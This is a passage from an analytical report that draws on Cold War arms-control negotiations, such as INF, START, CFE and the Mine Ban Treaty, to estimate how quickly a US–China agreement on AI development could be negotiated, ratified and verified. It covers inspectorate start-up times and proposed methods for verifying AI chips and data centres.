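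The theory fits most of the Cold War cases well. It fits the last stage of the test-ban dispute less well, because the two sides were only four inspections a year apart, at three and seven, and the military danger of four extra visits can hardly explain the deadlock. The theory is also relevant to AI, since *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of its proposal.

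### INF and START

The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In late 1979, NATO offered talks and announced that it would deploy 572 new American missiles in Europe from December 1983. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* recounts that Moscow at first refused to talk unless NATO cancelled the deployment, and that in November 1981, just before formal talks opened, President Reagan proposed that both sides give up all their missiles of this type. The treaty did roughly that six years later, so its central idea predated the formal talks.

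The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, and there were no talks in 1984. When they resumed in March 1985, the two governments had tied medium-range missiles to long-range weapons and space defences, so disagreement about space could hold up a deal on missiles in Europe. On 28 February 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to a separate treaty on medium-range missiles. The United States presented a draft four days later, and the leaders signed the treaty in December, just over nine months after the two sides separated the issues.

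Negotiators also had to satisfy allies. The Soviet Union wanted British and French nuclear forces to count towards the Western total, and NATO refused. In 1987 the Soviet Union raised the issue of the American warheads on 72 West German missiles. Chancellor Kohl resolved it in August by promising to dismantle the missiles if the treaty went through.

The INF negotiators needed inspections because the missiles were on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any missile-related site at any time. Soviet officials feared espionage, and American officials came to realise they did not want Soviet inspectors roaming American factories either. The CIA recommended giving up inspections.

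In late 1983, after the walkout, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor the gates of missile factories. By 1986, Sandia's engineers were working on specific designs. The eventual solution allowed permanent monitoring at one factory site in each country. At the Soviet site, a scanner could show whether a container held a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman argue that this made inspections much safer for the inspected side. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the risk after concluding that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence.

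It is hard to tell how much of this change came from better inspection methods and how much from a new leader who wanted a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* dates the progress from March 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that both sides must be open to a deal before it matters how verification is designed. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as New Books Network summarises it, argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or unrest at home can make arms control possible.

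The START talks on long-range weapons show that a willing leader is not always enough. They resumed in March 1985 in the same forum as the INF talks and under the same two leaders. The INF treaty was signed 33 months later and START 76 months later. Reagan and Gorbachev settled START's main limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, but their governments needed almost five more years to turn those limits into a treaty.

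Linkage caused some of that delay. Until September 1989, the Soviet Union made START conditional on limits to American missile defences. President George H. W. Bush also spent the first months of 1989 reviewing policy. But much of the work was technical. Negotiators had to decide, for example, how many warheads to count for a bomber armed with cruise missiles, and how to track the mobile missiles that both sides were allowed to keep.

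The INF Treaty was simpler because it banned all the missiles it covered, so any that inspectors found after the deadline were a violation. This supports Plan A's choice of a crude ban as the first step.

START also took much longer to ratify than INF, which took effect within six months of signature. The Soviet Union broke up less than five months after START was signed, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in four countries, and the treaty took effect only in December 1994. By then, Washington and Moscow had made other nuclear cuts through the unilateral initiatives of 1991.

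### The conventional-force talks

From 1973 to 1989, NATO and Warsaw Pact delegations met in Vienna to discuss reducing their troops in central Europe. They never agreed on how many troops were in the region. When the Warsaw Pact first supplied its own figures in 1976, its total was more than 150,000 below NATO's estimate. NATO wanted both alliances to come down to the same level, which would have required larger cuts in the east. The Warsaw Pact preferred cuts of similar size, which would have preserved its advantage. Inspectors might have settled the dispute over numbers, but Moscow resisted letting them in.

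Western governments also had a reason to keep negotiating even without an agreement. Members of the US Congress were pressing to bring American troops home from Europe, and the administration could answer that a unilateral withdrawal would weaken the West's position in the talks. Most of these fifteen years therefore count as waiting, even though delegations met regularly.

The CFE talks opened in the same city five weeks after the earlier talks closed, and produced a treaty in twenty months. By the time they opened, Gorbachev had announced a unilateral cut of half a million troops and accepted that the side with more weapons should give up more. The negotiators also chose to count and limit tanks and other heavy equipment instead of soldiers.

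The work took longer than the twenty months of talks, because diplomats had already spent almost two years agreeing which weapons and territory the talks would cover. Ratification then took two more years. Western governments objected that the Soviet Union had moved large amounts of equipment beyond the Urals, outside the treaty's area, before signing. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states had to divide its allowance among themselves.

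### Is fifteen years a natural duration?

The interval from Helsinki to CFE breaks down as follows.

| Period | Length | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 1975 to Jan 1984 | 8 y 5 m | review meetings, but no negotiation of new military measures |
| Jan 1984 to Sept 1986 | 2 y 8 m | Stockholm conference negotiates notification and inspection of exercises |
| Sept 1986 to March 1989 | 2 y 6 m | governments decide what CFE should cover |
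| March 1989 to Nov 1990 | 1 y 8 m | CFE negotiation |

The Stockholm and CFE negotiations together took four years and four months, less than a third of the total. The figure rises to about nine years if we include the meetings where diplomats agreed on the scope of each negotiation. Even then, nobody was negotiating anything that led to the treaty for the other six years.

Another test is to count from the last major political concession to signature.

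| Agreement | Concession | Time to signature |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Khrushchev accepts a partial ban, July 1963 | 1 month |
| INF | Moscow accepts a separate treaty, Feb 1987 | 9 months |
| SALT I | both sides narrow the agenda, May 1971 | 12 months |
| START | Moscow drops the link to missile defence, Sept 1989 | 22 months |
| CFE | Gorbachev announces unilateral cuts, Dec 1988 | 23 months |

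These figures make the negotiations look faster than they were, because anyone who knows how a negotiation ended can start counting from a late turning point. Counting START from the Reykjavik summit instead gives 57 months. Still, bargaining does not seem to inherently require fifteen years. The length depended heavily on when Soviet and American leaders wanted an agreement, and confidence-building was not the slow part.

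This is limited comfort for anyone with a five-year deadline. None of the five successful agreements went from first proposal to entry into force in under five years. SALT I was the fastest, at five years and ten months, and it required neither inspectors nor arms cuts. The sample is also favourable because it excludes the Vienna force talks and the complete test ban.

### What the waiting may have contributed

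Defenders of patient diplomacy can reply that the final negotiations went quickly only because of the years of discussion before them. The U.S. Department of State supports this view in its official history of the test ban, writing that long discussion had "clarified views and greatly reduced areas of disagreement" before the ten days in Moscow. ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, likewise connects the quick result to nearly a decade of deliberation.

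By 1963, however, the negotiators had mostly gained knowledge of which tests their instruments could detect and which terms the other side would refuse. They still had little trust in each other. At the opening meeting on 15 July, Khrushchev rejected even a single inspection as an opportunity for spying. In Kimball and Boese's account, he compared American assurances to those of a cat that promises to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon.

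The 1986 Stockholm agreement is better evidence for the value of confidence-building. The conference that produced it opened in January 1984, while the Soviet Union was boycotting both sets of nuclear talks. It ended with Moscow accepting on-site inspections of military exercises on Soviet territory, and American officers carried out the first one near Minsk in August 1987. When the CFE talks began, the negotiators no longer had to argue about whether inspectors could enter the Soviet Union.

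But trust built since Helsinki may have had little to do with why the Soviet leadership accepted those inspections. In August 1986 the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected in the Politburo that foreign inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, but the political leaders overruled him. Gorbachev's rise can explain the breakthroughs at Stockholm and in all three later arms treaties, so these do not count as four separate successes for gradual trust-building. The 1983 walkout is also hard to explain if trust had been growing steadily since 1975.

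The clearest benefits of the waiting years came from technical work. The experts of 1958 worked out what a test ban would require, and the Sandia engineers found a way to check missiles without exposing their design. The engineers did not need Soviet trust to begin, so the Pentagon could have asked them to start in 1979, when NATO first proposed the talks.

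## How the number of governments affects negotiating speed

Negotiations usually take longer when more governments take part, but the Cold War record shows that other factors also affect their speed. Twenty-two governments signed the CFE treaty after twenty months of negotiation, while the United States and the Soviet Union spent nine years on START. This matters for AI because some proposals need only the United States and China to agree, while others need most UN members.

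### Pairs, vetoes and thresholds

Any two governments in a negotiation may have conflicting interests. With *n* governments, the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2,

which gives 1 for two governments and 435 for thirty. This is an upper limit on the number of quarrels. Many pairs have little to argue about, and allies often bargain as a bloc.

The decision rule can matter more than the number of governments. Under consensus, a text passes only if nobody objects, so every government has a veto. Suppose each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting a draft. The chance that all of them accept it is about 90% with two governments and about 21% with thirty.

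A veto also rewards stubbornness. A delegation can announce that it will reject anything short of its demands, and the others must give way or wait. If a majority can decide, the same announcement is risky because the others may go ahead without that delegation. Häge's *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union* reviews studies which find that majority voting shortens EU decisions. But EU members must obey laws they voted against, whereas a state that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to join.

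The third source of delay is ratification, which comes after signature. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can hold it up indefinitely. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 needed ratification by any 40 states, and it took effect in 1999.

### What the data show

The clearest estimate comes from trade. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news archives for the date when governments announced each negotiation and the date when they reached a deal. The average gap was 28 months. They then estimated what affects the completion rate, meaning the chance that talks still under way will conclude in the next short period. With other factors held equal,

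completion rate is proportional to *n*^(−0.642).

Doubling the number of parties therefore cuts the completion rate by about 36%, with a margin of error running from roughly 24% to 46%.

| Governments | Pairs | Completion rate compared with two governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 6 | 15 | 49% |
| 30 | 435 | 18% |
| 128 | 8,128 | 7% |

The last row extrapolates the estimate far beyond an ordinary regional trade deal. Even so, the table suggests that counting pairs greatly exaggerates how much adding governments slows negotiations. Going from two governments to thirty multiplies the number of pairs by 435, but the talks would take about six times as long if completion rates stayed constant over time.

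The sample includes only signed agreements, so the results don't cover talks that failed. The estimate also becomes too imprecise to rule out no effect when Moser and Rose control at once for the participation of the United States, the EU and other trade blocs. They also find that having parties from different regions roughly halved the completion rate, a finding that applies even to a two-country deal on AI.

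In global trade rounds, the effect of a negotiation's subject can easily be mistaken for the effect of the number of governments. In 1947, 23 governments finished in six months, while the 123 governments in the round that ended in 1994 took 91 months. But 38 governments needed only seven months in 1950–51, and 26 needed 22 months a decade later. The later rounds also covered harder subjects than tariffs.

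There is less evidence on security treaties. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) found, using data on 168 agreements, that security negotiations lasted longer when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements from several fields, those with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. Governments in a hurry could therefore try a temporary limit on AI before a permanent one, however many of them take part.

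Signatories seem no less likely to ratify a treaty when it has many members. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, examined 128 arms control agreements and found no significant difference between two-party and multi-party treaties in the share of signatories that never ratified. They suspect that domestic politics matters more. In the United States, even a two-party treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, so 34 senators can block it.

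### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The standard example of slow diplomacy is the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. On 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, the members agreed to start developing rules. They gave themselves until 2028 and did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding.

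According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened during the final week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed. A clear majority initially supported a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed alternatives to its main terms, including "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate". On Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol" and then the presumption that the result would be one. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions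 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the members had settled for "elaborate". The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

Scheduling adds further delay. In October, the diplomat due to chair the committee on the mandate proposed fifteen negotiating days in 2027 and fifteen in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). This would spread six working weeks of bargaining over two years. Seven countries had asked for 25 days and a draft within a single year.

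The talks deadlocked because a rule required the consent of governments that preferred no agreement, not because there were 128 members. The United States and Russia would have produced no treaty even if they had met alone, since neither wanted one. Without them, the hundred or so countries that supported binding rules could probably have written a treaty fairly quickly.

### Landmines in fourteen months

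According to Maslen and Herby's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998), a conference under the same convention ended in May 1996 without agreement on effective measures against landmines, to widespread dismay. Supporters of a ban responded by leaving the forum. At the end of a meeting in Ottawa that October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called for governments to negotiate and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. The Austrian delegation had already brought a first draft to the meeting, according to a United Nations (2010) history of the negotiations.

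A core group of about ten states, including Austria, Canada, Mexico, Norway and South Africa, organised the work. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's records list expert meetings in Vienna in February 1997 and Bonn in April, a political conference in Brussels in June, and final negotiations in Oslo from 1 to 18 September. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, fourteen months after Axworthy's call.

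The Oslo rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that the chair never held a vote but could go with the majority view without waiting for everyone to agree. Because a vote was possible, no single government could block a decision. The United States sought concessions in Oslo, failed to get them and stayed out of the treaty.

The Mine Ban Treaty entered into force about two years and five months after Axworthy's call. SALT I took more than twice as long, though it had only two parties. The Mine Ban Treaty was faster partly because it relies mainly on members' own reports and has no standing inspectorate.

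This speed meant going ahead without the United States, Russia, China and India, which never joined. A similar process produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) attribute that treaty to a shared goal, a two-year deadline, voting and the inclusion of campaign groups. It has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are again not among them. Wan and colleagues recommend the same method for autonomous weapons, arguing that it would set a standard that could spread and could damage the reputations of those who ignored it.

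Powers that stay out of a treaty can also weaken the commitment of those that joined. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, have left the Mine Ban Treaty. Poland's withdrawal took effect in February 2026. Ukraine claims to have "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada and the UN say the treaty does not allow this. The treaty held for more than two decades before these withdrawals, so they are weak evidence that governments negotiated it too quickly.

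Simon Cleobury's *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (2023), published by the Singapore institute RSIS, describes a common dilemma in which the major powers can block an agreement inside a consensus body but stay away from one negotiated elsewhere. A treaty without them can still be useful if its benefits are local. For example, a country that clears its own minefields protects its own farmers whether or not Russia joins the treaty. Limits on the most advanced AI systems would achieve much less without the countries that build those systems.

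### Is AI a contest between two countries?

If only the United States and China can build the most advanced AI, they could negotiate alone and avoid the delays of involving more governments. The distribution of computing power gives this view some support. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States hosted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the data are from early 2025 and cover only 10–20% of the world total. They also count machines by location rather than by owner, and American companies own many of the machines in other countries.

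The remaining tenth is small compared with either country's share in a race. But it is ten times the hidden share of about 1% that Plan A would tolerate, so an agreement of that kind would almost certainly have to account for it.

Several companies in each country also compete at or near the frontier. They don't increase the number of governments negotiating, and their own governments can bind them by law. But they can lobby against a deal, and Cleobury argues that negotiators will have to include them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that companies, unlike armies, can also relocate to a country with looser rules. If a two-power agreement pushed researchers and data centres into third countries, it would create new parties that it did not cover.

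Downloadable models are another reason to doubt that a deal between only two countries would be enough. The best are only some months behind the leading closed models, and nobody can recall a model once it is published. If Washington and Beijing stopped, other countries could therefore start from close to the same level. But the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, so a deal between the two powers could restrict most future releases. Other countries would also still need large numbers of chips to train much better models from the existing ones.

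The chip suppliers are important here because Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced AI chips, South Korea supplies much of the specialised memory, and the Netherlands and Japan make equipment that chip factories need. Adding them to the United States and China makes six parties, or fifteen pairs. By Moser and Rose's estimate, six-party talks would be completed at about half the rate of two-party talks, which is a tolerable delay. Including Taiwan would be difficult because Beijing does not recognise its government and would not sign a treaty alongside it. Separate arrangements between Washington and the suppliers might work better than a six-party negotiation.

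Middle powers have their own reasons for wanting a role in negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes India as seeking its own role in AI governance and promoting a model for developing countries. These governments cannot prevent a US–Chinese agreement, but their cooperation would make the agreement harder to evade.

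The claim that AI has few essential players is reasonable for limits on the largest training runs over the next few years. It is much weaker for rules on using AI, for example in weapons, because dozens of countries can deploy systems that others have built.

### A two-power agreement that others join later

The 1963 test ban is a precedent for starting with a small group of governments. Three governments negotiated it and opened it to all others soon after agreeing on the text. More than a hundred states signed, but France and China refused and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. Countries that are still trying to catch up are the most likely to reject such an arrangement.

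Excluded governments would object on principle as well as out of self-interest, because two governments would be writing rules for a technology that affects everyone and might protect their own lead in the process. Carnegie warns that governments dissatisfied with existing institutions can look for a friendlier forum or create rival institutions.

The best reply is that the United States and China do not need anyone's permission to restrain themselves, and that their agreement would reduce a danger to other countries without taking anything those countries were entitled to. This reply works for a pause in American and Chinese training, but not if the two powers also deny chips to other countries or forbid them to develop what the two already have. The excluded governments would have a strong claim to take part in deciding on those measures, and probably to receive something in return, such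 as access to the resulting AI services.

Carnegie's broader proposal favours several overlapping institutions, with narrow coalitions for decisions that need to be quick and universal bodies for those that need broad consent.

Inspection is another reason to begin with two governments. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, gave START, its successor New START and the INF Treaty its highest scores for thorough verification. It attributes these scores to the two rivals' equal incentive and ability to demand checks from each other. In the centre's data, the parties inspect each other in 95% of two-party treaties, while 47% of multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors. Washington and Beijing could start with their own inspectors, but they would need to plan for a shared inspectorate before dozens of other countries joined.

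## How long a verification organization takes to start work

After an agreement is signed, any inspecting body needs legal authority, a budget, trained staff, agreed procedures and equipment before it can start work. The inspected government must also declare what it owns, so that inspectors have a claim to check, and then let them in. The bodies that verified past agreements took between six weeks and more than five years to complete these steps, and one has been unable to inspect anything for thirty years.

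### The INF inspectorate

The United States had no agency to carry out inspections when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website, records that Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create one on 15 January 1988. The On-Site Inspection Agency was formally established eleven days later. It had a director on 1 February and its first 40 staff a week after that.

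The agency could hire so quickly because it borrowed most of its people, mainly from the armed services. Its deputy directors came from the State Department, the FBI and the government's arms control agency, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. The Defense Nuclear Agency handled logistics, and the Defense Intelligence College organised the training. Many of the officers had been military attachés or weapons specialists, according to Harahan's encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, and noncommissioned officers worked as translators.

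Before the signing, negotiators had settled the inspection procedures and listed each side's missiles and sites, so the agency didn't have to negotiate its own rules or wait for a first declaration. It did have to practise being inspected, and in mid-June it staged a full rehearsal at Redstone Arsenal, a missile depot in Alabama that Soviet inspectors were about to visit, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*.

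Inspections under the INF Treaty began on 1 July 1988, less than seven months after it was signed. Over the next 60 days, American teams of ten could visit 130 sites on the Soviet side, and Soviet teams could visit 31 on the American side (Federation of American Scientists). The Soviet Union also had to create a new body, so the United States was not alone in moving quickly (The Moscow Times, *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*).

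The most advanced equipment, a scanner at the gate of the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, did not go into use until early 1990. For the first year and a half, inspectors measured containers and looked inside a few of them.

### Four international bodies

| Body | Founding text | Authority takes effect | First on-site inspection | Time from text to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM (Iraq) | April 1991 | April 1991 | May 1991 | 6 weeks |
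| On-Site Inspection Agency | Dec 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | 7 months |
| OPCW (chemical weapons) | Jan 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 | 4 years 5 months |
| IAEA (nuclear material) | Oct 1956 | July 1957 | 1962 | over 5 years |
| Test-ban organization | Sept 1996 | not yet | none | 30 years so far |

Ratification did little to delay the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute took effect within nine months. Inspections took longer to begin because governments had not agreed what they should involve, and the Soviet Union and India resisted them. The agency's board adopted its first inspection rules in 1961, for small reactors only, and inspectors began work the following year. The agency therefore already had inspectors when governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in July 1968, but governments still took until 1971 to write a standard inspection agreement.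 Finland was the first country to bring one into force, in February 1972.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) looks almost as slow if the wait for ratifications is counted, but it had inspectors at a destruction plant in Utah by the first week of June 1997, five weeks after its treaty took effect. The treaty opened for signature on 13 January 1993, according to SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), and could take effect only after 65 states had ratified it, which took until late 1996. A Preparatory Commission laid the groundwork in the meantime, as the OPCW's *Preparatory Commission* page describes. The members' first conference, in May 1997, approved more than 70 decisions on verification and administration. Most of them confirmed what the commission had already settled, Leklem notes in *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational*.

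A preparatory commission in Vienna has built most of the monitoring network for the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, although the treaty has not taken effect. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. More than 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are certified, and the network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect, so the commission's inspectors have only taken part in exercises.

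UNSCOM, the UN commission that disarmed Iraq after the Gulf War, started work the fastest. The Security Council ordered its creation on 3 April 1991, and the first inspection team, led by the IAEA, arrived about six weeks later, in mid-May. Governments lent the experts, and Iraq, which had just lost a war, could not sell its oil until it complied. Results came more slowly. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots at inspectors who were following trucks loaded with nuclear equipment, and Iraq did not admit to having made biological weapons until 1995.

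### Why some started sooner

The two fast bodies borrowed trained people, used existing methods, and did not have to wait for dozens of parliaments to ratify a treaty. The IAEA had to develop its methods, and the OPCW and the test-ban organization had to wait for ratifications. An international body can also move fast once it exists, as the OPCW did when it reached Syria within days of a decision in 2013.

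An agreement between the United States and China could not rely on an inspectorate imposed by the Security Council, as UNSCOM was, because both countries can veto the Council's resolutions. The On-Site Inspection Agency is the better model. Each government could form an inspectorate from its own officials and engineers and send it to the other's data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND expect a third-party inspectorate to take longer to set up than a national one, though the inspected side might trust it more. They suggest one compromise, a national office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

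A shortage of qualified staff could still cause delays. Congress warned after the INF Treaty that further agreements might soon need more inspectors with technical and language skills than the government had. An AI inspectorate would need people who understand large computing clusters and speak Chinese, and AI companies would compete for many of them.

The larger doubt is whether inspectors would have adequate methods. The INF Treaty covered about 2,700 missiles, which inspectors could count and measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told similar missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. They argue that AI has no comparable measurement that experts on both sides would accept as proof of what a system might do. This is a strong objection to a treaty about the behaviour of AI models,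 but it matters less for a treaty about chips, which inspectors can count.

### What AI inspectors could use

The most detailed time estimates come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each verification method would take to design and put into use.

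| Method | What it would show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | what each side claims to have | under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips | whether declared chips are present | under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances | whether chips leave | under 2 years |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | that the chips cannot easily train a large model together | 1–2 years |
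| Inspectors reading the code | what the chips are doing | 1–2 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work in a data centre both sides trust | whether the declaration is true | 1–6 years |
| Secure processor sealed in a tamper-proof case with each chip | what the chip is doing, without revealing secrets | 2–5 years |
| Link limits built into new chips | as for external link limits, but harder to evade | 3–5 years |

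Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures. They also assume that governments respond with the urgency the United States showed after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and that thousands of people are available for the work. Everything would take longer with ordinary political support.

The limit on data links could be the first method to restrict what chips do while leaving them useful. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions with a finished model requires far fewer chips working together. Technicians could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could still carry text answers, but not the data exchanged in training. Inspectors could check the cabling and leave cameras behind,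 without seeing any code. The drawbacks are that image and video services might suffer, and that new training methods need less communication between chips.

Baker and colleagues give no dates, but sort the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
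- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They consider the last three usable at short notice and call whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready". A determined government could get around the three technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. Existing security features are a weak foundation because individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken those of leading companies. Replacing four million insecure chips of one recent type would cost about $120 billion.

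The layers that depend on people work because large groups struggle to keep secrets. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 model, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use a small, closely watched team instead, and that automating AI research would leave fewer potential witnesses. These layers are therefore likely to weaken at about the time they are most needed. They may also be less effective in China than in the United States from the start, because a Chinese engineer would take a much greater risk than an American one by reporting a violation to a foreign government.

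### The state of the work in 2026

Later research has mostly confirmed this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 methods by readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Inspectors could visit data centres now, but counting operations on the chip itself still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that this feature would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

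Estimates differ on how soon a chip's location could be checked remotely. A chip can answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is. Ansari rates a software version as near-term and reports an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years. Much of the gap comes from the opponent they assume, a leading state that has physical possession of the chip and can extract its secret key and fake the reply. The longer estimate is therefore safer for an agreement between great powers.

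Other proposals try to avoid the hardest requirements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole cluster and the outside world, so the two sides don't have to agree on a trusted processor for every chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing verification on exported chips first. It rates on-site inspection as established and remote video inspection as relatively established. Export checks would give inspectors practice, but a buyer who wants American chips has a reason to let them in that a rival government lacks.

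In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think current methods are technically sufficient for monitoring declared sites and new chips, partly because inspectors can always fall back on cutting the power. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, over which past inspection talks broke down. They identify finding undeclared chips as the technical weak point. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones.

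### A deal signed tomorrow

Suppose the United States and China sign an agreement on 6 December 2026 to declare all their large AI data centres and train no new models above a certain size. Suppose it also includes inspection procedures, and both governments start applying it at once. If each side moved as fast as the On-Site Inspection Agency did, the first inspectors would arrive at the end of June 2027.

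| Layer of checking | Earliest date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | December 2026 | already operating |
| Interviews and whistleblower channels | spring 2027 | a few months assumed for legal protections |
| First declarations and chip counts | summer 2027 | INF precedent; the survey allows up to a year |
| Jointly monitored entrances | by end of 2028 | survey |
| Limits on data links | end of 2027 to end of 2028 | survey |
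| Re-running samples of declared work | end of 2027 to end of 2032 | survey |
| Secure processor beside each chip | end of 2028 to end of 2031 | survey |
| Operation counters in most chips | mid-2032 to end of 2034 | Ansari |

The survey dates from November 2024, so some of the work it gives timelines for may have already started. However, Ansari still placed the chip-based methods at the research stage in April 2026, and the table does not subtract the time that has passed since the survey. AI could speed up software development, but it would do less to speed up the manufacture and installation of millions of devices.

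Counting chips would be manageable. An inspector doesn't need to examine every chip on a declared list. If a share *f* of the listed chips is missing and the inspector checks *n* at random,

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of the items at a site are missing, 300 checks give a 95% chance of discovering the shortfall, however large the site. The survey cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, not all of them used for AI. At the INF pace of 130 sites in 60 days, one inspectorate could visit 500 in just under eight months. The number has certainly grown since that estimate, but two inspectorates would share the work.

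A chip count shows where the chips are, but not what they are doing. In the summer of 2027, inspectors could confirm that a site had been switched off, but they would need to read a running site's code to confirm that it was only serving customers. The limits on data links would partly solve this problem, and might arrive before or after mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder. Operation counters would come too late for nearly all the forecasts.

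The early methods are also the most intrusive. Because physical access can often replace missing technology, Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about a deal needed soon. But Soviet and American negotiators fought over access for decades, and in Gan's model governments abandon a pause when monitoring becomes too burdensome. A short deadline therefore leaves governments with the kind of inspection they have been least willing to accept. More research before a deal would help mainly by giving them a less intrusive option.

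Undeclared chips would remain the largest gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, with no owner identified, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Plan A would allow for about 1% of chips, or some 200,000, to be hidden. Governments have more power than a research group to demand sales records and could probably trace most of the rest. Until they did, inspectors might not know whether the agreement was working, even if they had verified every declared site.

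## Matching unilateral steps as a faster route than treaties

A government that acts alone saves the time needed to negotiate a treaty, ratify it and build an inspectorate. In a *reciprocal unilateral initiative*, it gives something up, says so publicly and invites its rival to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union used this method in 1991 to make deep cuts in their short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet reply came eight days after the American announcement.

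### Osgood's rules

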